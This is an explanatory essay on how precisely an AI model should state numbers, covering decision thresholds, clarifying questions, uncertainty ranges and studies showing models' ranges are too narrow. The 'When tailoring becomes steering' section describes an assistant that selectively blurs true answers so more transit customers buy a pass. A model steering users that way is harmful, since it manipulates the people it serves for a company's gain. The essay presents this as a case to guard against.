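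A user may also rely on one answer for several decisions, including some they haven't mentioned. Rounding must then keep the answer on the right side of every threshold involved. If the commuter's employer subsidised people who made more than 410 trips a year, rounding 420 to 400 would wrongly suggest that the commuter didn't qualify. An assistant that knows of both decisions can name both thresholds. If it doesn't know what else the user has in mind, it should give the estimate as well as the conclusion, which takes only a few extra words.

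In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) calculate the largest factor by which a piece of information could multiply someone's expected payoff, whatever the payoffs are, provided none is negative. If that factor is small, leaving the information out can't do much harm, whatever it would be used for. The researchers suggest this measure could be useful where payoffs are unstable or hard to specify, and mention settings with language models.

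In one example, a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, and an inspection can at most double what the buyer gets. The same limit applies to any single choice between two actions, because always taking the action that is better on average already secures at least half of what perfect knowledge would bring. The limit is therefore the same for the commuter who expects 420 trips and the one who expects 310, although knowing the exact number is worth 5 cents to one and $34 to the other. A limit this general is too loose to settle how to round a number for a particular decision.

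### Wrong guesses about the user's costs

An assistant that fits its answer to a decision can be wrong about the user's circumstances or preferences. Suppose it assumes a $3 fare, but the commuter qualifies for a $2.50 fare. The threshold is then 360 trips, and a commuter who expects 310 and follows the advice to buy the pass would lose $125 on average. The threshold also depends on how much the commuter dislikes buying tickets. At the $3 fare, a commuter who would pay $50 to avoid buying them should get the pass above 283 trips. Niu and Zhang assume that the value of each outcome is known, and leave for future work the cases where people's aims are implicit or changing.

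Small errors in the costs often matter little. In the catering example, if the assistant assumes that a missing meal costs $20 when it really costs $10, it recommends ordering 108 meals instead of about 104. The average cost rises from about $55 to $58, which is still slightly less than the $60 from ignoring the difference in costs and ordering 100. Small errors can matter more in a choice between two actions, because an error near the threshold can reverse the advice. The loss from a reversal is small if the error is small, but the $2.50 fare changed the threshold by 60 trips.

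Stating the assumption makes such errors easy to catch. "At $3 a trip, the pass pays for itself above 300 trips" lets the commuter notice the wrong fare, while "yes, get the pass" doesn't. If the assumption matters a lot, the assistant can also ask whether it's right.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the value of information is what a person could gain by using it optimally, and that people may misinterpret an AI's advice or give it too much or too little weight. The theoretical value can't be negative, but a commuter who reads "312" as a measured figure could end up worse off than one who heard "about 300, so it's a close call". When deciding whether to include a detail, an assistant has to consider how people will read it as well as what an ideal reasoner could do with it.

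### When tailoring becomes steering

An assistant that knows which action each answer will lead to can choose answers that produce the action it prefers, even without saying anything false. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion. In Berker and colleagues' description, an informed sender commits in advance to what it will reveal in order to influence what someone else does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transit company's assistant can predict that half of the company's customers will make 240 trips and half will make 340. The customers know about the split but not which half they belong to. A customer who buys the pass loses $180 if they make 240 trips and saves $120 if they make 340, so a customer with no further information expects to lose $30 and doesn't buy it.

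If the assistant gives everyone their exact number, the half who will make 340 trips buy the pass, and the average gain across all customers is $60. But the company could sell more by making some of the answers vaguer. The assistant could say "between 240 and 340 trips" to everyone who will make 340 and to just under two thirds of those who will make 240, and "240" to the rest. Even customers who know this policy would work out that someone who hears the range has slightly more than a 60% chance of making 340 trips:

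0.6 × $120 − 0.4 × $180 = $0

Buying is just worthwhile at slightly better odds than that. About 83% of customers now buy the pass instead of 50%, and their average gain falls from $60 to almost nothing. Every answer was true, but the company gained by choosing which customers got the coarse one.

The threshold rule would not have allowed this, because a range of 240 to 340 includes both customers who should buy the pass and customers who shouldn't. A coarse answer is safe when it leaves out only distinctions that make no difference to the user, given the user's own costs. An assistant should therefore use those costs to decide how precise to be, and be equally precise whichever option comes out ahead. If it tells one commuter "about 310, just above the 300 you'd need", it should tell another "about 290, just below the 300 you'd need", and not "around 300".

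## When the assistant does not know the user's decision

Few users explain why they want a number. The commuter with the travel pass would probably type "How many trips will I make this year?" without mentioning the pass or its price. The assistant can guess the purpose, ask about it, or write an answer that suits several purposes.

People often guess why someone is asking a question and answer accordingly. If a stranger asks for the time and your watch reads 3:08, you will probably say "3:10". Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, argue that people do this because the rounded time is easier to process and often has the same consequences for the person who asked. *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions* describes four more experiments on how people answer this question, and also explains rounding by what suits the listener.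 The speaker can see the exact minute, so they aren't rounding because their evidence is weak.

### Working back from the question

In a study the psychologist Herbert Clark published in 1979, researchers phoned liquor merchants and asked, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" Before asking, some callers said "I want to buy some bourbon", and others said "I've got $5 to spend". Merchants gave a plain yes or no significantly more often to callers who had mentioned the $5, and more often gave the other callers an exact price. The question was the same each time, so the merchants must have decided how precisely to answer based on what they thought the caller was trying to do.

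Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, in *Why do you ask?*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. It works like this:

1. The person asking has a purpose, such as finding out whether $5 is enough.
2. For each question they could ask, they consider what replies they would get and how much those replies would help, and subtract the effort of asking. They tend to pick the question that comes out best.
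3. The answerer works backwards. A purpose becomes more likely if someone who had it would probably have asked this question.
4. The answerer favours replies that do well on average across the possible purposes, after allowing for the cost of a longer reply.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule:

P(purpose | question) ∝ P(question | purpose) × P(purpose)

Suppose a shopper asks a bike shop's assistant, "Does this bike weigh more than 15 kg?" It weighs 13.2 kg. The shopper may have a car rack with a 15 kg limit, or may be comparing several bikes. Say that 30% of the shop's customers who ask about weight have a rack in mind and 70% are comparing. Of the rack owners, 60% would ask about the 15 kg limit and the rest would ask for the weight. Only 5% of those comparing would mention 15 kg. The chance that this shopper has a rack is then:

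(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 84%

That leaves a 16% chance that the shopper is comparing bikes and needs the actual weight. If the assistant just says "no", a shopper who is comparing has to ask again, which takes perhaps 20 seconds. The average loss is 0.16 × 20 ≈ 3 seconds. Reading "it's 13.2 kg" takes every shopper about one second, so the assistant should add it.

If the shopper had started with "My rack takes bikes up to 15 kg", the starting probability of a rack might be 95% instead of 30%. The same calculation then gives 99.6%. The average time lost by answering only "no" falls to about a tenth of a second, so the weight is no longer worth adding. With the times assumed here, the assistant should leave the weight out only when there is less than a 5% chance that the shopper needs it. If the bike weighed 14.9 kg, the rack owner would want to know too, because a heavy lock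 could take it over the limit.

Hawkins and colleagues' simulation of the whiskey calls shows a weaker effect than this. Their simulated merchant gave the correct exact price with probability 0.18 to callers who wanted to buy whiskey and 0.11 to callers with $5 to spend. In both cases, the correct yes or no was the most likely reply. The merchant gave wrong answers at least a third of the time, because the simulation started with a 40% chance that the caller only wanted to know whether the shop took credit cards, and a wrong price wouldn't harm that caller. An assistant built on this model would need a separate rule against false answers, which the later version has.

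The model also predicted people's choices in a guessing game. One player, the questioner, had to find a particular animal behind one of four gates and could ask about only a "dalmatian", "dog", "pet" or "animal". The other player then opened one gate. When asked about a "dog", most people revealed the poodle rather than the dalmatian, presumably because a questioner looking for the dalmatian would have asked for it by name. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with people's choices, compared with 0.80 for a version that interpreted each question literally. But in a pilot whose instructions were less explicit about the questioner's limited options, some people seemed to interpret the questions literally.

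### From wanted facts to decisions

In that first version, a purpose was a fact that the questioner wanted to know. *Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the purpose as a decision problem of the kind van Rooy describes. Its standard example is a customer who asks a bartender for iced tea when the bar has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay.

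Linglib, a code library of models from linguistics, has a simplified version that shows how the model decides how much to say. It gives each reply a usefulness score of up to about 10, averaged over what the customer might want, and subtracts roughly one point for each drink mentioned. Leaving out a small bonus for being informative, the scores are:

| Reply | Usefulness | Drinks mentioned | Score after cost |
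|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 3.40 | 0 | 3.40 |
| "No, but we have iced coffee" | 5.56 | 1 | 4.56 |
| "No, but we have soda" | 4.24 | 1 | 3.24 |
| "No, but we have Chardonnay" | 3.31 | 1 | 2.31 |
| "No, but we have all three" | 7.13 | 3 | 4.13 |

Listing every alternative is the most useful reply, but naming only the best one is better overall because it is shorter. In 30 scenarios like this one, people named only the best alternative 52% of the time, offered no alternative 20% of the time, named a similar but less useful one 18% of the time, and listed everything 10% of the time.

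The most useful detail also depends on the situation. *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions* (Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins) describes a friend who asks for a blanket when you have only bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet. You would offer the sleeping bag if the friend has guests staying over, but the bubble wrap if the friend needs to pack a mirror.

The model has a setting for how much the answerer cares about helping with the decision rather than simply informing the listener, where 1 means caring only about the decision. Linglib gives the best-fitting value as 0.96 for the iced tea scenarios and 0.29 for the ones like the blanket. Because the values differ so much between two similar experiments, a single number copied into an assistant can't be expected to work.

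### Combining the model with a language model

A larger obstacle is that the researchers had to list the possible purposes and replies by hand. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, for parts of this work. Depending on the version, GPT-4o-mini suggested purposes, questions and replies, rated how useful each option would be, or judged whether a reply was true. The paper compares each version's replies with people's replies in the 30 scenarios.

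Most versions that kept the steps separate came close to the hand-built model, and a couple seemed to fit people's answers slightly better. A single prompt describing all the reasoning steps did worse than versions that split up the work. The language model's usefulness ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings, but it made more mistakes when judging whether a full reply was true.

GPT-4o-mini's guesses about the purpose of a question were plausible but narrow. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked people why someone might have asked the question, people gave more varied reasons and often drew on the social situation, while the model's guesses were mostly about the item requested. This is a serious weakness when choosing how precise to be, because an assistant can't allow for a decision it hasn't thought of. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, but it was still an advance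 on those of 2023, when *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* found that most language models failed to adjust their answers as people do.

The iced tea experiments are about which extra facts to mention. Only the whiskey and clock studies are directly about how precise a number should be, and both tested people.

### Asking the user

If guessing is too risky, the assistant can ask. The policy that Dong and colleagues propose uses the value of information to decide whether a question is worth the interruption:

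1. The language model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It considers some questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each possible answer, it estimates how the probabilities would change and which action would then be best. This gives the question's value of information.
4. It subtracts the cost of asking.
5. If the best question still comes out above zero, the assistant asks it and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts.

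The same calculation can settle a question about precision. Suppose a user asks how much paint a flat needs. There is a 70% chance that they are working out a budget, for which a rough figure will do, and a 30% chance that they are about to order the paint. Measuring the walls takes 20 minutes. Someone who orders from the rough figure has to make a second trip to the shop, which takes an hour. The average time lost is:

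- give everyone the rough figure: 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes
- ask everyone to measure the walls: 20 minutes
- ask what the figure is for, and request measurements only from those who are ordering: 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, plus about half a minute for the question

Asking is clearly best. It would still be best if the chance of ordering were anywhere between roughly 1% and 97%, so the assistant doesn't need a good estimate of that chance.

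The bike shop's assistant, by contrast, has no reason to ask "Are you comparing bikes?", because answering would take the shopper longer than reading "13.2 kg". A more precise answer generally contains the less precise one, so the same answer can often serve both a user who needs the detail and one who doesn't. It is worth asking how much precision the user needs when the extra detail takes real work to get or would make the rest of the answer hard to find.

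Ambiguity is different, because one answer usually can't serve both readings of a request. Experiments on clarifying questions have studied this problem. Dong and colleagues used a guessing game with 100 animals, medical diagnosis from a list of 15 diseases, a choice between three flights, and online shopping with details such as size and colour removed from the request. None of these tasks measured how precise an answer should be.

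They compared their policy with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. It matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical tasks combined, where the baseline is the best one found after trying nine settings:

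| Cost of each question | Best baseline | Dong and colleagues' policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

The policy asked too many questions when the penalty for each was high. At a penalty of 0.20, it would have done better to ask none. One likely reason is that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, and a correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward. An assistant that overestimates the value of its questions will annoy the busiest users most.

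### When users can correct the answer

Users can also correct a wrong guess by replying "no, I meant the other one", which may be quicker than answering a question first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its method, REVOIR. An assistant using it asks only if asking looks better than acting now and perhaps being corrected.

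One test used ambiguous factual questions. When simulated users could correct the answer, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Methods that only tried to reduce uncertainty got about as many answers right as REVOIR when corrections weren't possible, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Giving that model more time to reason didn't improve its decisions about when to ask, and above the "low" setting it asked very few questions.

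In their other test, an assistant prepared meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After learning from some example users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that real users might be less patient or less clear than simulated ones.

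An assistant shouldn't rely on users to correct the precision of its answers, because they can correct only the problems they notice. A commuter who is told "about 300 trips" can ask for more detail if they want it. But if they don't know that the pass breaks even at 300, they won't realise that the answer is too rough to show whether the pass would save them money. And a commuter who is told "312" can't tell whether the last digit means anything.

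### Training a model to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train the model to ask clarifying questions, rather than adding a calculation when it answers. In their example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. It also adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

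On a set of questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.795 for overlap with the right answers, up from 0.581 before this stage of training. It asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. A version given only a prompt to choose between asking and answering asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones.

Even 26% is a lot, because only 16% of the questions in that data set are ambiguous. About three in five of the trained model's clarifying questions would go to users who had already been clear. Also, the missing year in the example affects which figure the user wants, not how precise it should be. A model could learn to ask "2018 or 2019?" every time without learning whether to answer in dollars or millions of dollars.

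### When to ask during a long task

For an agent that works through many steps, the timing of a question matters too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points. On one set of tasks, when agents with an unclear goal got the missing information a tenth of the way through, at least one of three attempts succeeded 78% of the time. That fell to 50% when the information came three tenths of the way through and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as never getting it. Information about which data to use helped until roughly the halfway point.

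When agents could choose whether to ask the user a question, those running GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, those running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and those running Gemini 3 Flash in none. Agents running the first two models asked their first question about halfway through on average, which is too late to ask about an unclear goal. All three models now have successors.

An agent can easily adjust the precision of its figures late in a task, provided it has kept the detail. If it finishes a sales report and then learns that the board wants figures in millions, it can quickly round them. But it can't split annual totals into months if it never collected the monthly data. So the agent should ask at the start whether the user needs figures by month or by year, and it can ask about rounding later or not at all.

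### Giving the answer in layers

For short answers, the assistant often doesn't need to guess the user's decision or ask about it. It can give a round figure, say at what figure the advice would change, and offer more detail. For the commuter, it would give the estimate and the 300-trip threshold as before, then add, "I can break the estimate down by month."

Each layer takes time to read, so enough people have to find it useful. Suppose the monthly table takes 30 seconds to read and another 10 to request. If the first reply includes it, everyone spends 30 seconds on it, and if not, only those who need it spend 40. The table should therefore go in the first reply only if more than 75% of users need it (30 ÷ 40). That figure is somewhat lower if readers can skip the table, but skipping is harder on a phone or a voice assistant.

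The answer should include the break-even point even if fewer users need it, because a user who has never thought about it won't know to ask. But the assistant still has to guess which decision is likely. A distance or a date could matter to dozens of decisions, and listing a threshold for each would be worse than listing none. A user who asks for Everest's height probably needs only "8,849 metres", without an offer of more information.

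When users ask for short answers, assistants can leave out the most useful part, the explanation of the trade-off. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 scenarios in which a user had to choose between options, and counted answers that told the user what to do without explaining the trade-off. With neutral information in the assistant's memory, at most 3% of answers did this. A stored preference for short answers raised the rate to between 3% and 38%, depending on the model, and an explicit request to keep things simple raised it to between 15% and 55%. Answering in two stages lowered the rate for most models, for example from 60% to 15% for a DeepSeek model. These figures are rough because there were only 20 scenarios, and the scenarios weren't specifically about numbers.

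A short answer can still include the trade-off. "About 310, and the pass needs 300" is seven words. If the user wants a short answer, the assistant should drop the offer of a monthly table before it drops the threshold.

### When another program uses the number

Sometimes the answer goes unread to a spreadsheet, a tool or another agent. A request for a data file, or for a value to put in a particular field, is good evidence of this. Rounding for readability then has no benefit and can carry an error into later steps, as with Lewis's famine estimate.

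Suppose an assistant estimates that packaging costs an online shop 3.47 cents per order, with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 cents, and a program multiplies this by 50,000 orders. The total is $1,735, with a standard uncertainty of $100. If the assistant had rounded its estimate to 3 cents, the total would have been $1,500, and the rounding error of $235 would have been more than twice the uncertainty. Rounding to 3.5 cents would have changed the total by only $15, so rounding to the nearest tenth of a cent does little harm here.

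Light rounding can do more harm when a program subtracts one number from another. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high might show 74.4 kg one week and 73.8 kg the next. Neither reading is accurate to the nearest kilogram, but the 0.6 kg difference may well be real, because the same error is in both and cancels out. If an assistant rounds both readings to 74 kg, the difference disappears.

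The assistant has to explain the uncertainty well enough for it to be useful. If it sends each reading with "± 3 kg" and the program assumes the errors are independent, the program will calculate the uncertainty of the difference between two readings as √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 kg and treat the change as noise. The assistant should say that the readings share the 3 kg error and give the scatter between them separately.

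A good answer for a program might have separate fields for the value (3.47), the standard uncertainty (0.2), the unit (cents per order) and the source. But "3.47 cents" alone in a chat would mislead a person, so the program that shows the result to a person should round it. Here, it should display "about $1,700".

This arrangement fails if a program along the way drops the uncertainty field. The risk is greater when the next program is a language model, which may copy "3.47 cents" into a sentence and leave out the rest. There seem to be no published experiments on how often that happens. Until there are, an assistant passing a number to another model in ordinary text should put the uncertainty next to it, as in "3.47 ± 0.2 cents", as it would for a person who might copy the figure.

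None of this helps if the assistant invented the 3.47. Adding a made-up "± 0.2" would make the total look more reliable than the guessed number alone.

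## Single figures, ranges and how far models' ranges can be trusted

Suppose a car owner asks an assistant what a repair will cost, and the car will be worth $1,500 once it runs again. If the cost could be anywhere from $800 to $2,500, "about $1,400" is a poor answer, even if it is the best single estimate. The owner should pay for an $800 repair but scrap the car rather than spend $2,500, and the range lets them see that they need a firm quote before deciding. If the cost were sure to fall between $800 and $1,200, "about $1,000" would be enough, because repairing the car would be the right choice at any price in that range.

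A range also helps someone who has to plan for the bad end. A drive to the airport that usually takes 50 minutes might take 90 in heavy traffic. Missing a flight is much worse than waiting at the gate, so the best figure to act on differs from the best estimate, as with the party meals. If the traveller only wants to know when to leave, the assistant can give just the bad end, such as "allow 90 minutes in case of traffic".

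Many questions don't need a range. A cook converting a recipe has to weigh out one amount, and a form with one box takes one number. A range can also hide the most likely value. Someone told that a drive takes "35 to 90 minutes" may guess about an hour, although it usually takes 50 minutes. It is often best to give both the range and the most likely value.

The assistant also needs some basis for the ends of the range, because made-up ends are as falsely precise as a made-up single figure.

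### What a range means without a percentage

Suppose an assistant tells a librarian to expect "80 to 120 people" at a talk, and the librarian puts out 120 chairs. If turnout follows a normal distribution, the chance of running out of chairs is 25% if this is a 50% range, 5% if it is a 90% range, and 0.5% if it is a 99% range. The assistant could make clear which range it means by adding a few words, as in "nine times out of ten, between 80 and 120".

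Models sometimes give a range without saying how likely the true value is to fall within it. In an example from *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), GPT-5.1 forecast that Montreal's population in 2027 would be about 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. It based the low end on a decline and the high end on the recent trend continuing, but gave no probability that the population would fall outside the range.

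Qin and Andriushchenko also tested prompts that didn't mention a confidence level. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 75% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% ranges, and 68% of the time when it gave no percentage. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 74% and 67%. Someone who asks these models for "a range" on similar questions should therefore expect the true value to fall outside it about a third of the time.

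### How readers react to ranges

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that stating uncertainty reduced people's trust in numbers and their source only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words rather than figures. This bears on the worry that ranges make the speaker seem less trustworthy. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read facts about topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty when it was included.

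Those experiments measured whether people trusted a range, not how they understood it. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people differ a lot in how likely they think each value inside a range is. People who were better with numbers more often thought that values near the middle were likelier, and adding a best estimate made that reading more common. The librarian would therefore learn more from "probably about 100, and nine times out of ten between 80 and 120" than from the range alone. Neither study involved chatbots, but they give little reason to avoid ranges for fear of losing users' trust. The bigger problem is whether models' ranges are accurate enough to deserve that trust.

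### Scoring a range

The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the true value. For 90% ranges, it should be close to 90%. But a forecaster could reach 90% by answering nine questions with "between zero and a trillion" and the tenth with a range that is certain to miss, so a fair score also has to account for how wide the ranges are.

The usual choice is the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972. If α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allows (0.1 for a 90% range), then:

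score = width + (2/α) × distance from the true value to the nearest end

The second part is zero if the range contains the true value. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, 2/α is 20. If 130 people come to the library talk, a forecast of 80 to 120 misses by 10 and scores 240, while a forecast of 60 to 140 scores 80.

| 90% range | True value | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
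| 80 to 120 | 130 | 40 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 240 |
| 60 to 140 | 130 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 80 to 120 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 to 140 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With a multiplier of 20, forecasters do best by giving their honest 90% range. Raising the top of the range by one person always adds 1 penalty point, but removes 20 if the turnout is higher still, so it helps on average when the chance of a turnout above the range is more than 1 in 20. The same is true of lowering the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance beyond each end and contains the true value 90% of the time. For a 99% range the multiplier is 200, and the forecast of 80 to 120 would score 2,040.

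A narrow range that just misses the true figure can score better than a wide range that contains it. If 121 people came, 80 to 120 would score 60, while 60 to 140 would again score 80, which is worse. That seems right, since the narrower forecast would have been more useful to the librarian.

Errors on big numbers dominate the average. A single forecast of a country's population could outweigh a thousand forecasts of turnout, so Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms first, which measures each error relative to the size of the answer.

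### What the tests found

Four recent tests asked language models for ranges with a stated confidence level:

- Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduced FermiEval, a set of rough-estimate questions from the Science Olympiad. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The models gave a lower and an upper power of ten for each of 500 test questions.
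- Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the answers from raw data, so the models couldn't just recall a published figure.
- Qin and Andriushchenko used 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, with answers from September 2025 to January 2026. The models could search older articles.
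- Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, gave models an invented story and a table of data, and had them write code to estimate how much one thing affects another.

| Test | Models | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 9% to 44% |
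| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 90% | 61.5% (DeepSeek V3.2) to 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Leban and colleagues | Twelve, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 | 95% | 39% overall, 46% for GPT-6 Astra |

All of these models' ranges were too narrow, but how much too narrow depends heavily on the kind of question, so a hit rate measured on one kind is little help in predicting the hit rate on another. In the two tests that included Claude Opus 4.5, its 95% ranges for the survey statistics contained the true value 43% of the time, while its 90% ranges for the news questions did so 65% to 73% of the time.

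The news questions may also have been easier than intended. They were supposed to have uncertain answers, but one of the paper's three examples asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035. The countries agreed to $300 billion a year in November 2024, so a model that found the right article didn't have to forecast the figure.

Hit rates on the news questions fell as the numbers got larger. Most models were above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, while most were below 65% for answers over 100,000. Every model tended to give wider ranges, relative to the size of the answer, when its estimate was further off. A much wider range can therefore warn a user that the estimate may be less accurate, even if the stated 90% confidence is too high for wide and narrow ranges alike.

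More reasoning helped some models, but not reliably. Hobor and colleagues ran most of their models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found no significant change in the overall hit rate. Larger models had higher hit rates, with 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the news questions, going from low to high effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's hit rate from 65% to 73% and those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by two or three points, but lowered GPT-5.1's by one point.

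### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

The test by Leban and colleagues is the most informative about current models because it shows how their ranges failed. In 72% of the misses, the model's estimate was within 25% of the true effect but its range was too narrow. These ranges typically needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. The figure was 1.8 times for GLM 5.3 and six to eight times for GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B, so no single correction would suit every model.

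The hit rate was 79% when the data were clean and 29% when the models had to work from the noisiest measurements. Nearly all the failed attempts used standard statistical methods to calculate the range. These methods probably failed because they allowed for random variation between samples but not for every error that could arise in reconstructing a variable from noisy measurements. A person who ran the same code would have got the same narrow range. An assistant that reports such a range should say what the range leaves out, as in "this doesn't allow for errors in the sensor readings".

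The models' estimates of the survey statistics were often wrong. For percentages from a US health survey, their median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Widening a range around 18% until it included 40% would make it correct but hardly useful.

In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, access to web search increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. The researchers had chosen statistics that weren't already published, so the models may have found figures for similar but different groups.

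In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked older models, including o4-mini, for a full probability distribution for each of 178 statistics, which gives a range at any confidence level. The models' estimates were generally no more accurate than an average from five randomly chosen members of the group in question, such as five patients or five companies, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. But when they combined o4-mini's distribution with data from five members, the result beat the data alone about 70% of the time. A model's guess can therefore be a good starting point for someone who is going to collect data anyway.

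### Whether models adjust to the requested confidence

A 95% range should be wider than a 60% range for the same question. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini on nearly 7,000 questions with numerical answers. These are GPT-4o-mini's hit rates with the simplest prompt:

| Questions | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
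|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Medical exams | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| General knowledge | 69% | 68% | 67% |

On the medical questions, the model gave much the same ranges whether it was asked for 60% or 95% ones, so it looks perfectly calibrated at 60% and badly overconfident at 95%.

Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the width of a range and the requested confidence. This is weak evidence on its own, because the answers ran from below zero to nearly 10 trillion, and such differences in scale would hide any widening. The flat hit rates are better evidence, and the researchers reached the same conclusion using measures of relative width.

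Newer models widen their ranges when asked for more confidence, but not enough. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. As the requested confidence rose, so did the gap between that percentage and the share of ranges that contained the correct answer.

### Fixing the range and asking for the probability

An assistant could instead fix the range and estimate how likely it is to contain the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this called LifeEval. The researchers told each of 11 models a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model then gave the probability that its guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from US government life tables.

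On average, the models gave a 34% chance that a guess was within 1 year of the correct answer, but the true probability was only 10%. They gave an 81% chance that it was within 20 years, and the true probability was 92%. Their stated confidence was therefore too high for narrow ranges and too low for wide ones.

The five reasoning models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, did much better than the rest. Their average confidence was 53.5%, compared with a true figure of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5%, compared with a true figure of 52.8%. The result is promising for fixed ranges, but the life tables are public, and the models may have learned from them. Nobody seems to have compared the two ways of asking on the same questions with current models.

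The models often stated round probabilities. Among the chat models, 91.4% of the probabilities were multiples of 5, and for GPT-4o and three others all of them were. The reasoning models averaged 61.1%, but ranged from 99% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini seems not to have favoured multiples of 5, since they make up 21 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100. Rounding matters little when the confidence is off by 24 points, as it was for guesses within 1 year.

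Some newer models hardly vary their confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on each of 123 factual questions, averaging 98.5%, but was right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% for 97 of its answers and got 95% of those right, but only 65% of the 20 answers it put at 80% to 89% were right. The "90%" a model attaches to a range can also be falsely precise.

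### Why the ranges are too narrow

Epstein and colleagues suggest that models leave out the tails of the distribution, the unlikely values at either end. In their theory, a model has a reasonable probability distribution for the answer, but each response is based on only a slice of it, as if that slice were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range covers 99% of the slice, so its expected hit rate is 0.99 × 65% ≈ 64%. A 90% range would be right 0.90 × 65% ≈ 59% of the time. The expected hit rate can't exceed 65%, whatever confidence level the user asks for.

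The paper presents this as an assumption, and the main evidence is that hit rates barely change with the requested confidence. GPT-4o-mini's were 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure could easily be off by a couple of points, so the results roughly fit the assumption.

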